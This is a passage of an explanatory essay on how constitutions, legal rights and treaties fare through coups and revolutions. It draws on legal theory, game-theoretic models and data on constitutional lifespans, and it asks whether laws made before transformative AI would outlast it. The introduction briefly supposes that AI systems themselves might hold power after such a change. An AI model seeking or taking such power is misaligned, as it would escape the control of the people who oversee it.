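# How constitutions, legal rights and treaties fare through radical political change, and whether laws made before transformative AI would outlast it

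## What does it mean for a legal commitment to survive a political upheaval?

Constitutions, guaranteed rights and treaties are commitments that people in power make on behalf of those who will hold power after them. Many of these commitments end when a government falls to a revolution, a coup or an invasion. Others last, sometimes in odd ways. Hungary's communist parliament passed a constitution as Act XX of 1949, modelled on the Soviet constitution of 1936. When communist rule gave way in 1989, the ruling party and the democratic opposition agreed to rewrite the whole text, but they did it by amending the old Act. *Continuity with Deficiencies* (Jakab and Sonnevend, 2013) calls the result "substantively new, but formally old". The amended text was meant to serve only until Hungary had a new constitution, according to the 1989 preamble quoted by the Venice Commission (2011), the Council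 of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law. The new constitution took effect on 1 January 2012, more than twenty years after communist rule ended.

The question of what outlasts an upheaval now also arises for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and the distribution of power at least as deeply as the Industrial Revolution did. A law or treaty can take a decade to win, and people deciding whether to work for one want to know whether it will still count after such a change. If whoever holds power by then (a government, a company, a small group, possibly AI systems themselves) ignores it, it will have made a difference only until then. If it holds, winning it may matter far more than anything else those people could have done. *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* is a self-described wake-up call to one such group, campaigners for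 animals, to rethink their plans. No law has yet been tested by transformative AI, so the evidence has to come from earlier upheavals.

### Terms

Anyone who wants to count constitutions needs a rule for what counts as one. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, set out to record the constitutional history of every independent state since 1789, and the Comparative Constitutions Project's *CCP Data* carry that chronology forward to 2025. Their rule has three alternative tests, and a document or set of documents has to meet only one of them:

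- it bears the name "Constitution", "Fundamental Law" or "Basic Law";
- it contains explicit provisions that make it the highest law;
- it changes the basic pattern of authority by establishing or suspending an executive or a legislature.

About nine in ten qualify by name. The last test brings in Saudi Arabia, which has no formal constitution, because three royal decrees of 1992 set up its system of government. Israel's Basic Laws count by name, even though parliament passes them by ordinary majority. The rule leaves out court rulings and unwritten conventions, however much they matter in practice, because nobody could list them consistently for every country.

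Entrenchment means making a rule harder to change than ordinary law, for example by requiring a referendum. An amendment changes a constitution through its own amendment procedure, and a replacement brings in a new constitution without following that procedure. On this definition, the United States Constitution replaced the Articles of Confederation, because the founders ignored the Articles' amendment procedure, while Hungary's 1989 rewrite was an amendment. The size of the change does not determine which it is. South Korea has overhauled its constitution by amendment for each of its six republics, whereas Afghanistan made minor changes in 1990 and called the result a new constitution. Suspension means that rulers set the constitution aside. Elkins and colleagues treat a formally suspended constitution as ended, but concede that their method may miss cases in which a ruler starts ignoring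 a constitution that is still formally in force.

A regime change is a marked shift towards or away from democracy, whether or not the constitution changes. Elkins and colleagues count a move of three or more points on Polity, a widely used scale of democracy, as a regime change. The Dominican Republic had gone through 29 constitutions by the time they wrote, under consistently authoritarian rule. Colombia went through several regime changes under a single constitution, and Chile's 1980 constitution, which the dictator Augusto Pinochet commissioned, outlasted his rule.

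A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law. States normally continue to exist when their governments fall, so a coup does not threaten a treaty in quite the way it threatens a constitution.

### Four senses of survival

People who say that a legal commitment survived may mean that its text is still in force, so courts and officials treat it as valid law. They may mean that the document that replaced it contains the same text, as when a new constitution keeps many of the old one's clauses. They may mean that those in power obey it, which political scientists call compliance. Or they may mean that it still has the effect it was meant to have. A commitment can lose that effect even if everyone obeys it, because circumstances change. For example, a ban on one kind of weapon does little once armies have a better kind that the ban does not cover.

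The Hungarian constitution shows that a guarantee can be legally in force and still have little effect. In 1972 parliament amended the constitution to guarantee fundamental rights to all citizens, not only to workers. *Unrevolutionary Revolution?* (Roznai 2021) describes the change as window dressing for foreign policy purposes that made no real difference in practice. A researcher who relied on the text alone would have mistaken it for a real advance in rights.

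Researchers can check from documents whether a text is in force or whether a successor repeats it, and they can do this for hundreds of constitutions at a time. To find out whether a text was obeyed or had any effect, they need evidence about what governments did, which is scarcer and more open to dispute. But someone who depends on a right for protection needs it to be obeyed, and may care very little which document contains it.

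### What a revolution does to the law

A coup is treason under the constitution it overthrows. If it succeeds, its leaders start issuing laws, and sooner or later a judge has to decide whether those laws are valid. The old constitution cannot authorize them. If that constitution is gone, it is also unclear why anyone should still follow the ordinary laws made under it.

The best-known answer comes from the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen (1881–1973). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pure Theory of Law* explains, Kelsen held that a law is valid when a higher law authorised people to make it. A Californian statute is valid because California's constitution lets the legislature pass it, and that constitution is valid because of the United States Constitution. The chain stops there because no higher law authorised the first constitution. Kelsen accepted David Hume's argument that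 no "ought" follows from facts alone, so he concluded that anyone who treats the law as binding must presuppose that the first constitution is valid. He called this presupposition the basic norm (*Grundnorm*).

Kelsen nevertheless tied the basic norm to facts. He held that a legal order is valid only if the population by and large follows it, a condition he called efficacy. Suppose that republicans overthrow a king and people come to obey the republic. Lawyers will then presuppose a new basic norm that gives authority to the revolutionary government. Old statutes can continue with the same contents, but they are now valid only because the new order expressly or tacitly accepts them. If the uprising fails, the republicans' acts remain treason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies this dependence on facts as the weak point, because if what people actually do settles which basic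 norm holds, it is hard to see how Kelsen has avoided deriving an "ought" from an "is".

For Kelsen, a revolution is any change of constitution that breaks the old constitution's own rules for change, whether a crowd or a single general brings it about. Roznai objects that this leaves out transformations that followed those rules, such as France's turn to the Vichy regime in July 1940 or Hungary's to democracy in 1989. He and Gary Jacobsohn prefer to define a revolution as a fundamental shift in how a country experiences constitutional government, however it happens. Their definition fits the history better, but Roznai admits that it no longer gives a clear yes or no. Courts faced with a coup wanted a clear answer, and many of them adopted Kelsen's definition.

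Pakistan's Supreme Court was the first to do so expressly, in *State v. Dosso*. *Jurisprudence of Successful Treason* (Mahmud 1994) traces that case and those that came after it. On 7 October 1958 President Iskandar Mirza abrogated the constitution of 1956, dissolved the assemblies and declared martial law. A further order kept existing laws in force and provided for government "as nearly as may be in accordance with the late Constitution", subject to whatever the new regime chose to enact. The appeals before the court concerned people convicted under a colonial criminal regulation of 1901, which two lower courts had struck down for violating constitutional rights. Twenty days after the coup, and without citing any evidence that the regime was in control, the Supreme Court held that the coup was a source of law because it had succeeded. The rights that the lower courts had relied on no longer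 existed, because the new rulers had not re-enacted them, so the colonial regulation stood. Most of the old law therefore survived the coup, but without the rights that had limited the government.

Uganda's High Court followed the Pakistani judgment in 1966, calling it and Kelsen's theory "irresistible and unassailable". The court relied on affidavits from government officials as proof that the new order was effective.

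Rhodesia was harder, because a rival was still claiming authority. In November 1965 the white minority government of Southern Rhodesia, a British colony, declared independence without Britain's consent and issued its own constitution. The constitution of 1961 had entrenched a declaration of rights, so that only a referendum of the four main racial groups could alter it. The new one left such clauses to the legislature and dropped the provisions for eventual majority rule. Two detained activists challenged their detention, and in January 1968 five appeal judges split over the answer:

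- Two, including Chief Justice Hugh Beadle, held that the government was in control in fact but not yet lawful, and could do only what its predecessor could have done under the constitution of 1961. For Beadle the difference lay between a regime that *seems* likely to last and one that *is* likely to last.
- Two accepted the constitution of 1965 outright.
- The fifth, John Fieldsend, did not accept that judges could sit to decide whether the constitution that had created their court had disappeared. He would uphold some of the regime's acts out of necessity, provided they did not defeat the rights of citizens.

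The appeal went to the Privy Council in London, the highest court for British colonies. In *Madzimbamuto v Lardner-Burke* (1969), decided in July 1968, the majority held that a usurper cannot be lawful while the legitimate government is still trying to regain control. They did not dispute the results in Pakistan and Uganda, where no such contest was under way. Within the year, the Rhodesian court responded that Britain had no foreseeable prospect of unseating the regime, so the 1965 constitution was now the only valid one and the London ruling did not bind Rhodesian judges. Fieldsend, who had resigned that March, later became the first chief justice of Zimbabwe, the country's name under majority rule.

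Critics have attacked this use of Kelsen on several grounds. Pakistan's Supreme Court overruled *Dosso* in *Jilani* (1972). It pointed out that the regime the judges had found effective one day had fallen the next, and that Kelsen was describing how lawyers think and had given judges no rule for deciding cases. Kelsen himself had called the opinion that his theory could bind a judge "foolish". The legal philosopher John Finnis went further and argued that a coup need not break the legal system at all. In his view, a legal system continues because the society it orders continues, so most of the law can remain in force without a new basic norm.

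R.W.M. Dias raised what seems the most damaging objection, that effectiveness is whatever judges choose to regard as effectiveness. He argued that the Rhodesian judges, through successive rulings, had helped to build the control that they then reported as a fact. J.W. Harris defended them, arguing that the evidence pointed to success whatever they decided, though he allowed that a judge might have a moral duty to refuse. Mahmud thinks courts should decline to answer the question and leave it to politics.

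In practice, judges have had little room to act on any of this. Mahmud surveyed cases from eleven post-colonial jurisdictions and found that, with one exception, courts validated every usurper regime that was still in power. In *Jilani*, the court condemned a military government that had already lost power, but five years later it upheld a new one on grounds of necessity and let it amend the constitution. Nigeria's Supreme Court did defy a sitting junta when it ruled on 24 April 1970 that the constitution still stood above military decrees. On 9 May the junta decreed that its seizure of power had been a revolution and that no court could question its laws, and the judges gave way.

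In Madagascar, Colonel Michael Randrianirina announced on 14 October 2025 that his army unit had taken power and suspended the constitution and the High Constitutional Court, according to International IDEA's *Military takes power as President Rajoelina is impeached* (2025). The same court then gave him the powers of the president, who had fled. Under the constitution, those powers should have passed to the president of the Senate, but the Senate had just removed its president. The court used that vacancy to justify inviting the colonel to take over, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *The Madagascar upheaval*. The court's approval helped him. The African Union suspended Madagascar for an unconstitutional change of government, but the Southern African Development Community did not, because a court had transferred the power.

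In October 2025 Colonel Randrianirina announced that Madagascar's constitution was suspended. In December three of his appointees replaced Constitutional Court judges who denied having resigned, according to International IDEA's *Junta replaces three Constitutional Court judges following disputed resignations* (2025). The following May an opposition member of parliament asked the court to remove Randrianirina for repeatedly violating the constitution. Africanews' *Madagascar's top court dismisses lawmaker's bid to oust military ruler* (2026) reports that the court refused, ruling that the request did not meet the constitution's requirements for removing a head of state.

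## Why would the powerful obey rules made before they took power?

A court can force either party to honour a private contract, but a constitution has no such enforcer, because the government it limits controls the police and the army. Elkins and colleagues describe the judges who might object as "long on right but short on might", and therefore agree with the political theorists Russell Hardin and Peter Ordeshook that a constitution is not a contract. Rulers who keep to a constitution probably do so because of how they expect other people in the country to react if they break it. Political scientists call a rule self-enforcing when those in power obey it without an outside enforcer, because breaking it would leave them worse off.

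### How a written rule can restrain a ruler

Hardly any ruler can govern if the whole population resists together. But someone who resists alone risks prison and achieves nothing, so each person wants to know whether others will join in. That is hard to judge when people disagree about what the ruler is allowed to do. Hardin, Adam Przeworski and Barry Weingast all argued, in different forms, that a constitution helps people act together. If it limits presidents to two terms, everyone can see when a president has overstayed and knows that others can see it too.

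Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, modeled this idea as a game between a ruler and two groups of citizens, A and B. In an example with illustrative numbers, each group has 8 if the ruler respects its rights. A violation takes 6 from the victim, but only 3 of that reaches the ruler. A group that resists loses 1. If both groups resist, the violation fails and the ruler falls. If only one resists, the violation succeeds. Holding office is worth 2 to the ruler.

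| What happens | Ruler gets | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler respects both groups | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Ruler abuses both, neither resists | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Ruler abuses both, only A resists | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Ruler abuses both, both resist | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Ruler abuses A, neither resists | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| Ruler abuses A, only A resists | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| Ruler abuses A, both resist | 0 | 7 | 7 |

Suppose for now that the ruler has to treat both groups alike, and abuses them. If A expects B to resist, A does better by resisting (7) than by giving in (2). If A expects B to give in, A does better by giving in too (2) than by resisting alone (1). B faces the same choice. The game therefore has two equilibria, meaning outcomes in which nobody gains by changing course alone. In the obedient one, both groups are ready to resist, so the ruler respects their rights and gets 2 instead of 0. In the abusive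 one, neither group expects the other to resist, so the ruler abuses both and gets 8. The two equilibria differ only in what people expect of each other, not in how rich or well armed anyone is, and a written rule can change those expectations.

A ruler who abuses only one group is harder to stop. B loses nothing when the ruler abuses A, and would lose 1 by helping. If this happens only once, B stands aside and the ruler gets 5. B has a reason to help only if the situation will recur and B may need A's help next time. It is then worth giving up 1 now to avoid losing 6 later, unless B cares very little about the future. But if B doubts that A would return the favour, the ruler can go on abusing A for as long as B tolerates it.

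Weingast applied the game to England's Glorious Revolution. Charles II had moved against the Whigs with the support of their rivals, the Tories. When his successor, James II, turned on the Tories as well, leaders of both parties united against him in 1688. The Declaration of Rights of 1689 then listed acts the Crown must not commit, which gave both parties a common standard for judging the Crown's conduct.

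The United States nearly failed the same test in the 1790s, when the governing Federalists used their powers in ways their opponents thought illegitimate. Weingast, quoted by Econlib, recounts that James Madison and Thomas Jefferson thought the Constitution had failed. It survived partly because enough Federalist voters agreed with Jefferson about the abuse and deserted their own president, John Adams, in the 1800 election. In the terms of the game, these voters were members of B who came to the aid of A.

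Many governments ignore clear constitutions, so clear wording is not enough to make them obey. Elkins and colleagues argue that people will unite to defend a rule only if they know and respect it, which is more likely when the public helped adopt it. Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast (2015), in *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution*, add that a constitution has to lower the stakes of politics. Leaders who expect to lose their property or freedom once they leave office have a strong reason to break the rule that would remove them.

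The game's payoffs are consistent with both obedience and abuse, so they do not determine which one a country ends up with. Myerson, in *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria*, looks for the explanation in what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points, things that lead everyone to expect the same outcome. A crown can be a focal point. It adds nothing to the wearer's strength, but people obey whoever wears it because they expect everyone else to. Focal points are easy to identify afterwards, but it is much harder to predict whether a particular constitution will still be one after a coup.

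### Whose resistance matters?

Elkins and colleagues think that elites are more likely than ordinary citizens to enforce the rules. A ruler needs generals, officials and financiers, and has to promise them something in return. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, starts from the ruler's temptation to break those promises once the throne is secure. The ruler can cheat supporters one at a time if they have no contact with each other, but if they meet at a court, he may lose everyone's support by cheating one of them in front of the rest. A ruler who wants loyal followers in the next fight therefore has reason to accept a court that could bring him down. However, the court protects only promises made to people whose support he needs.

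Erturk describes a similar check. Elites want a state strong enough to punish those among them who break ranks, but not strong enough to plunder them all. If they act together, obeying when they support the state's threats and refusing when they don't, the threats they oppose become harder to carry out.

Rulers also rarely carry out their own orders. Dragu and Polborn (2013) model how this separation between making policy and executing it can lead a government to respect legal limits. An illegal order to detain thousands of people needs police officers, jailers and clerks, any of whom may worry about what will happen to them later. A ruler who could automate enforcement would no longer depend on them.

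### Legal power and actual power

Moe argues in *Power and Political Institutions* that theories of this kind are really about cooperation and treat power as peripheral. The criticism applies to Weingast's game, in which the two groups can always bring the ruler down if they act together. The game leaves out any group too weak to threaten anyone, even with allies.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson distinguish legal (*de jure*) power, which a group holds because the rules give it votes or offices, from actual (*de facto*) power, which comes from arms, money and organisation. A group that loses legal power can respond by spending more on lobbying, bribery or armed men, and it has more reason to do so because the law no longer protects its interests. A small elite with a lot at stake will often find this easier than a large public does, since each member gains more from the effort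 and fewer people have to agree.

In their model, this extra spending can partly or fully offset the change in the law. A country can then become and remain a democracy while its economic rules still favour the old elite. Their main historical example is the American South. After the Civil War, constitutional amendments freed the slaves and gave Black men the vote, but the planters kept most of the land. Within a few decades, white elites had used violence, and then restrictive voting laws, to take back much of what they had lost, even though the amendments remained in force.

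A law meant to bind future rulers may therefore achieve little if it transfers rights without any of the means to defend them. But offsetting that transfer takes money and effort, and an elite will not always find it worthwhile. The model allows for anything from no offset to a complete one, so we have to look to the historical record to see how often elites do this.

### Why promises fail when power is about to shift

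Two sides may both want a bargain but be unable to make one because one of them will later be strong enough to break it. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) uses this commitment problem to explain wars between states, which have no higher authority to enforce their agreements, but the reasoning also applies to factions inside a country with a weak government.

Suppose two sides have 100 to divide this year and another 100 next year. They can share it peacefully or fight. If they fight, each side loses 10 and the winner takes everything from then on. One side is declining. It would win a war this year with probability 0.7, but next year with probability 0.3.

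- If it fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130.
- If it waits and fights next year, it can expect 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20 from that year. The side that has risen by then can offer it 20 and no more, on a take-it-or-leave-it basis, and it will accept.
- So even if the rising side hands over the whole 100 this year, peace is worth at most 100 + 20 = 120 to the declining side.

The declining side therefore fights, although a deal could leave both sides better off. If the rising side gave up 100 this year and 35 next year, the declining side would have 135 instead of 130. The rising side would keep 65, whereas a war this year would leave it with 0.3 × 200 − 10 = 50. But next year the rising side would have no reason to give up 35, because its opponent would settle for 20. Both sides can foresee this, so the declining side can't rely on the promise.

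Whether the declining side fights depends heavily on the size of the shift. If its chances fell only to 0.5, it could count on 40 next year, peace would be worth up to 140, and it would have no reason to fight. With these numbers, the danger of war begins when its chances would fall below 0.4. The result also depends on who makes the offers. If the declining side could make the final offer next year, it could hold out for 40, which would be enough to keep the peace, because the risen side would expect only 60 from a war. If the declining side's chances would fall below 0.2, no way of bargaining would prevent war. In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell proves more generally that fighting becomes unavoidable once the shift in power is larger than everything the two sides would save by not fighting. Foreign aid or a loan can prevent war by letting the rising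 side pay more up front.

Powell shows that Acemoglu and Robinson's account of coups works in the same way. Suppose that the poor govern after a transition to democracy, and a recession leaves the rich with little to lose from a coup. The poor can cut taxes on the rich to zero at once, but that may not be enough to prevent one. A credible promise of low taxes in later years would be enough, but the poor can't make one, because the rich will be unable to threaten a coup once the economy recovers, and the poor will then raise taxes again. So the rich stage a coup during the recession. A constitutional limit on taxes would benefit both sides if the poor obeyed it in good years, but nothing in the model makes them do so.

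Fear of losing power also motivates people to write durable laws. Powell cites Rui de Figueiredo's work on parties that expect to lose office for a long time. Such a party may lock in a rigid policy even though a flexible one would work better, because this is its only chance to choose.

The best evidence for Powell's approach comes from long civil wars. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 39 lasted at least ten years. The main rival explanation, that each side misjudges the other's strength or resolve, fits these wars less well because the two sides usually know each other well after years of fighting. Powell calls the emphasis on commitment a research "bet" based on limited evidence. He also worries that his condition requires implausibly large shifts in power, since a side that sees itself falling behind can spend more on arms.

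*When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro's account of his joint work with Alexandre Debs, narrows the theory further. Economic growth rarely shifts power that far or that fast, and most of the large, rapid shifts come from military programmes that a government chose to start. If rivals can see such a programme clearly, they will threaten to attack before it is finished, so the government will not start it. On this view, war requires uncertainty about what the other side is building, and that uncertainty is also a central difficulty for arms control.

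### What interest leaves out

Most people obey the law without regularly calculating whether it still benefits them. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) reviews research in which people follow rules for other reasons. The psychologist Tom Tyler found that people are more likely to comply with legal rules that they believe treat them fairly. In experiments, people also punish bad behaviour even when doing so leaves them worse off, which makes it a little less unreasonable to resist alone in Weingast's game.

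Judges and officials may be loyal to their profession or to the law itself. But Fieldsend's resignation did not stop the Rhodesian court from accepting the rebel constitution, so such loyalty probably restrains a ruler only when many officials share it. One reason they might, according to the economist Kaushik Basu, is that each official enforces the law partly because the others do. The law can therefore coordinate officials as a constitution coordinates citizens.

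Reputation can also give a government a reason to keep its promises. If it breaks one treaty, other states may be less willing to sign the next. This is still self-interest, but over a longer period, and it weakens when a ruler no longer needs partners.

Hadfield and Weingast accept that such motives exist, but object that the theories built on them assume respect for law without explaining where it comes from. They make the opposite objection to theories that start with a government able to punish everyone. In their own account, ordinary people enforce rules by refusing to deal with those who break them, which works only if they share a standard of wrongdoing that is clear, public and stable. They admit they do not yet know how to create such an order where none exists. Greif and Laitin (2004) identify a related gap in *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change*. If everyone does best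 by keeping an institution going, it is hard to explain why institutions so often change from within.

### If power moves suddenly

Suppose one group gains a decisive military advantage within a year while the constitution stays the same. In Weingast's game, the result depends on whether the other groups could still bring the ruler down together. If they could, the equilibrium in which the ruler obeys the rules is still available, although people may no longer be sure who would join them. If they could not, resisting together leaves each group with a payoff of 1 instead of 7, and abuse is the only equilibrium left. Grossman's *Constitution or Conflict?* (2002) uses a different argument to reach a similar conclusion, that a constitution can enforce itself when no party has a big advantage in civil conflict.

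Acemoglu and Robinson's theory implies that the new military power will matter more than the old legal rights. The group that holds this power could take over the existing offices and leave the constitution alone, or rewrite it. Those who have lost power will look for other kinds of actual power, such as money or foreign allies. If they succeed, the old rules may keep some force.

In Powell's model, the dangerous time is the months before the shift. The side about to lose its position has reason to attack or stage a coup while it still can, whatever the other side promises. If it doesn't, it should expect to keep roughly what it could win by fighting after the shift, which was 20 in the example and could be nothing if the shift were larger.

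If habit and legitimacy matter as much as some argue, compliance with the old rules should decline more slowly than the power of the people who backed them. Officials trained under those rules would keep applying them for a time, and the new rulers might hesitate to break a constitution that most of the country, including their own soldiers, grew up respecting.

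## How long do constitutions last?

Habit, legitimacy and fear of resistance can all lead a ruler to keep a constitution, but we can't work out from theory how often they do. To find out, Elkins and colleagues counted every national constitution since 1789. They estimate that half are gone within about twenty years.

### Counting lifespans

Researchers at the Comparative Constitutions Project built their chronology from reference collections, such as *Constitutions of the Countries of the World*, and from histories of individual countries. They are confident that they have found nearly all new constitutions but are less sure about amendments, which tend to be less well documented. The 2007 paper excludes the United Kingdom.

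Elkins and colleagues count a constitution's lifespan from when a country adopts or reinstates it, including interim constitutions, until another constitution replaces it or rulers formally suspend it. Of the 792 constitutional systems they found up to 2006, 518 had been replaced, 82 had been suspended and 192 were still in force. They counted only the last event in each calendar year, so the data omit a few constitutions that began and ended within the same year.

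The average lifespan is hard to calculate because nobody knows how long the 192 constitutions still in force in 2006 will last. Leaving them out would discard many of the most durable constitutions, and treating them as if they had ended in 2006 would understate how long they last. The team instead used the methods that medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. A constitution adopted in 1996 and still in force in 2006 counts as surviving at each age up to ten. The calculation excludes it at later ages and does not count it as having ended.

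The hazard rate is the chance that a constitution ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. Researchers calculate it by dividing the number of constitutions that ended at each age by the number still under observation at that age. The survival curve shows the share still in force at each age. If 70% of constitutions last ten years and 4% of those end during the next year, 67.2% last eleven.

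### Nine years or nineteen?

On the survival curve in a 2007 paper, about 7% of constitutions end in less than two years, as France's first, adopted in 1791, did. Half end by age 18, and 19% remain at age 50. Elsewhere, the same paper gives the share remaining at age 50 as 25%, without explaining the difference.

Descriptions of the team's later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), disagree about the median. The figure is nine years in the publisher's description and nineteen in the version on the website of the University of Illinois's Cline Center. Nineteen is almost certainly right as an estimate of how long constitutions last, since it is close to the 18 years in the 2007 paper and is the predicted life expectancy given in the book's *Conclusion*.

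The figure of nine may be a misprint, but an early draft suggests another explanation. In that 2006 draft, Elkins and colleagues reported a median lifespan of "only eight years" for the 736 constitutions they had found by then. A median that low probably comes from counting the current age of constitutions still in force as their full lifespan, so that one adopted in 2000 would count as having lasted only five years.

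The 2007 paper's mean lifespan of 17 years may have the same problem. If half of constitutions survive to 18 years and a fifth to 50, and they end at a fairly steady pace in between, the mean should be well over 20, because the few that last a century raise it. The median is therefore the safer figure. Nineteen years is also the limit that Thomas Jefferson proposed for every constitution, because he estimated that a majority of the adults alive at its adoption would be dead by then.

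### Does age make a constitution safer?

A constitution might become more secure with age, as people grow attached to it and learn to recognise violations, but it might also become outdated. Germany's constitution of 1871, for example, devoted 11 of its 78 articles to railways and the telegraph.

In the 2007 data, a constitution's risk of ending in a given year peaks near age 10 and again near age 35, and stays fairly high for most of the first fifty years. Elkins's blog post *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009) quotes the book's revised estimate, which has a single peak of 27 in 1,000 a year at age 15 and falls to 20 in 1,000 by age 50. The early peak appears in both estimates, but the later one disappeared in the revision, so it is probably not a sound basis for a theory.

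The revised rates also look too low. Even if the risk stayed at its peak of 27 in 1,000 every year, half of constitutions would still be in force after 25 years, which doesn't fit a median lifespan of nineteen. Smoothing or another statistical adjustment may have lowered the rates, so the post is better evidence for how the risk changes with age than for how high it is.

If the yearly risk of a constitution ending never changed and half were gone after 19 years, 16% would be left after 50 years. That is close to the estimated 19%, which suggests that age alone does little to protect a constitution before 50. If the paper's other figure of 25% is right, age matters more. The average yearly risk would then fall from about 3.8% in the first 18 years to 2.1% over the next 32, compared with 3.0% under the 19% estimate.

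At the same constant risk, a constitution would have a 69% chance of lasting another ten years and a 48% chance of lasting another twenty. These are averages across very different countries, so they are only a starting point for judging any particular constitution.

Constitutions are much more likely to last two centuries than they would be if their risk of ending were the same every year. *Norway's Enduring Constitution* (Ginsburg and Melton, 2014) reports that 18 independent states adopted 37 constitutions between 1789 and 1814, and that two of these, the American and the Norwegian, were still in force two centuries later. With a constant risk and a median lifespan of 19 years, fewer than one in a thousand would last that long.

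A hazard rate that falls with age doesn't show that age protects constitutions, because it may reflect which countries' constitutions are left. Suppose that half of all constitutions are in unstable countries, where 10% end every year, and half are in stable ones, where 1% do. The average yearly risk starts at 5.5%. After twenty years, most of the constitutions in the unstable countries have ended, and the average risk for those that remain across both groups is about 2.2%, even though no constitution has become safer.

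### Differences between regions and periods

Regional averages vary widely. *Post-WWII Constitutional Downturn?* (Jones 2025) updates some of them with newer data from the Comparative Constitutions Project. It groups the United States and Canada with Western Europe, and the Caribbean with Latin America, so its regions don't exactly match the earlier ones.

| Region | Mean lifespan in years, to 2006 (Elkins and colleagues) | Mean lifespan in years, to 2025 (Jones) | Mean age of constitutions in force, 2025 (Jones) |
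|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 32 | 43 | 105 |
| Asia | 19 | – | – |
| Latin America | 12.4 | 15.2 | 42 |
| Africa | 10.2 | – | – |
| Oceania | – | 52 | 67 |

In Africa and Latin America, 15% of constitutions ended in their first year, according to Elkins and colleagues.

These averages count every constitution once, so countries that frequently replace theirs have the most influence. If one country keeps a constitution for 100 years and another goes through ten in the same period, the mean lifespan is about 18 years across the eleven constitutions, but 55 years if each country's average counts equally.

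Hispaniola, the island shared by Haiti and the Dominican Republic, is the extreme case, with 7% of the world's constitutions in the 2007 data. *Book Review*, a 2009 review of the team's book, suggests that leaving the island out would probably lengthen the average at least a bit. The world mean would rise from 17 years to about 18 at most, even if every constitution on Hispaniola had lasted no time at all. For Latin America and the Caribbean, Jones's figures imply a rise from 15.2 years to 17.3.

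Constitutions do not seem to have become more durable over time. Elkins and colleagues estimate that they lasted an average of 21 years up to the First World War and only 12 since. Recent constitutions have had less time to grow old. The team says its estimates allow for this, but the low overall mean leaves some doubt. Their statistical model, which accounts for national wealth, constitutional design, and upheavals such as wars and coups, is better evidence. It estimates that constitutions adopted since 1945 have a 72% higher yearly risk of ending than those adopted before 1919.

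Jones found the opposite trend in many Western European and Latin American countries. France's 13 constitutions from before 1945 lasted 12 years on average, while the two since have averaged almost 40. Spain went from 11 constitutions averaging 12 years to two averaging 29. Ecuador and Argentina were among the exceptions, replacing their constitutions more often after 1945 than before.

For Latin America and the Caribbean, Jones reports that constitutions lasted an average of 17.9 years before the war and 30.8 years since. Both figures are higher than the region's overall average of 15.2 years, which would be impossible if all three counted every constitution equally. Jones presumably averaged within each country first, so that Costa Rica's one post-war constitution, in force for 76 years, counts as much as Ecuador's twelve, which lasted six years on average. The study also leaves out Africa,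 Asia and Eastern Europe. It doesn't show that constitutions worldwide now last longer, though it does show that many countries have become less likely to replace theirs.

### The constitutions in force now

A country normally has one constitution at a time, so the number in force follows the number of independent states. It was 192 in 2006 and is probably still close to 200.

Many constitutions now in force are much older than nineteen years, because those that ended early are no longer counted. None of the 25 Western European and North American countries in Jones's group has adopted a constitution this century. The median age of their constitutions is 76 years, the age of Germany's. The mean is 105, but this is misleading because it includes the United Kingdom's unwritten constitution, which Jones dates to 1689. Applying the worldwide median lifespan of nineteen years to a country like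 Germany would greatly overstate the risk that its constitution is about to end.

Only 14 of more than 900 constitutions worldwide had lasted 100 years by 2014, according to Ginsburg and Melton. Sweden's lasted 165 years before it was replaced in 1974, and Liberia's lasted 133. Mexico's and Liechtenstein's have passed 100 years since 2014. The share is small partly because most of the 900 were written in the last hundred years, too recently to have lasted that long.

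Countries appear to have replaced their constitutions less often this century. The Living Library's *Explore the world's constitutions with a new online tool*, from 2013, counted 39 constitutions written since 2000, 19 of them African. That is about three a year, or 1.6% of the constitutions in force, compared with the 3.6% a year implied by a median lifespan of nineteen years. The count may be too low if it left out constitutions that countries adopted and then discarded since 2000.

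More recent data also suggest a slow pace. The Comparative Constitutions Project's *Chronology of Constitutional Events v6 Out Now!* lists the latest additions to the data, including new constitutions in Gabon and Togo in 2024 and in Guinea in 2025. It also records that Syria suspended its constitution and adopted an interim charter in 2025. If these were the only changes in those two years, about 1% of countries changed constitutions each year.

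Elkins and colleagues estimated in 2007 that the average citizen outside North America and Western Europe would live under six or seven constitutions. At the slower pace of three replacements a year worldwide, someone who lived to 70 would see one or two. It is too early to tell whether that pace will last.

### What a lifespan can hide

A constitution's measured lifespan depends partly on how researchers treat interruptions. Argentina's constitution dates from 1853 but was out of force from 1966 to 1983. Ginsburg and Melton add the years before and after the interruption, which gives about 145 years by 2014. Jones counts only from the reinstatement, which gives 42 years by 2025.

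A constitution can also change a great deal without ending. Norway's has had 316 amendments, in 67 different years. In 1814 it limited the vote mainly to property holders and civil servants, and it barred Jews from the country until 1851 and Jesuits until 1956. Amendments removed these restrictions and helped turn a constitutional monarchy into a parliamentary system. The census counts it as one constitution throughout, and would do the same if amendments had removed rights.

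Amendments are far more common than replacements. The latest version of the chronology added 74 amendments and four new constitutions. ConstitutionNet's *A Year in Constitution-Building* reports that a 2025 amendment in Hungary opened the post of prosecutor general, previously reserved for career prosecutors, to political appointees. Djibouti dropped its requirement to put a new constitution to a referendum, and both countries' constitutions remained in force after these changes.

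A constitution can also stay in force while political life bears little resemblance to it, and the survival curve counts those years in full. Mexico has had the same constitution since 1917, but Elkins and colleagues say that it did not match how the country was run until the 1940s and brought no real political competition until amendments in the 1990s.

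## Which upheavals end constitutions, and which do constitutions outlive?

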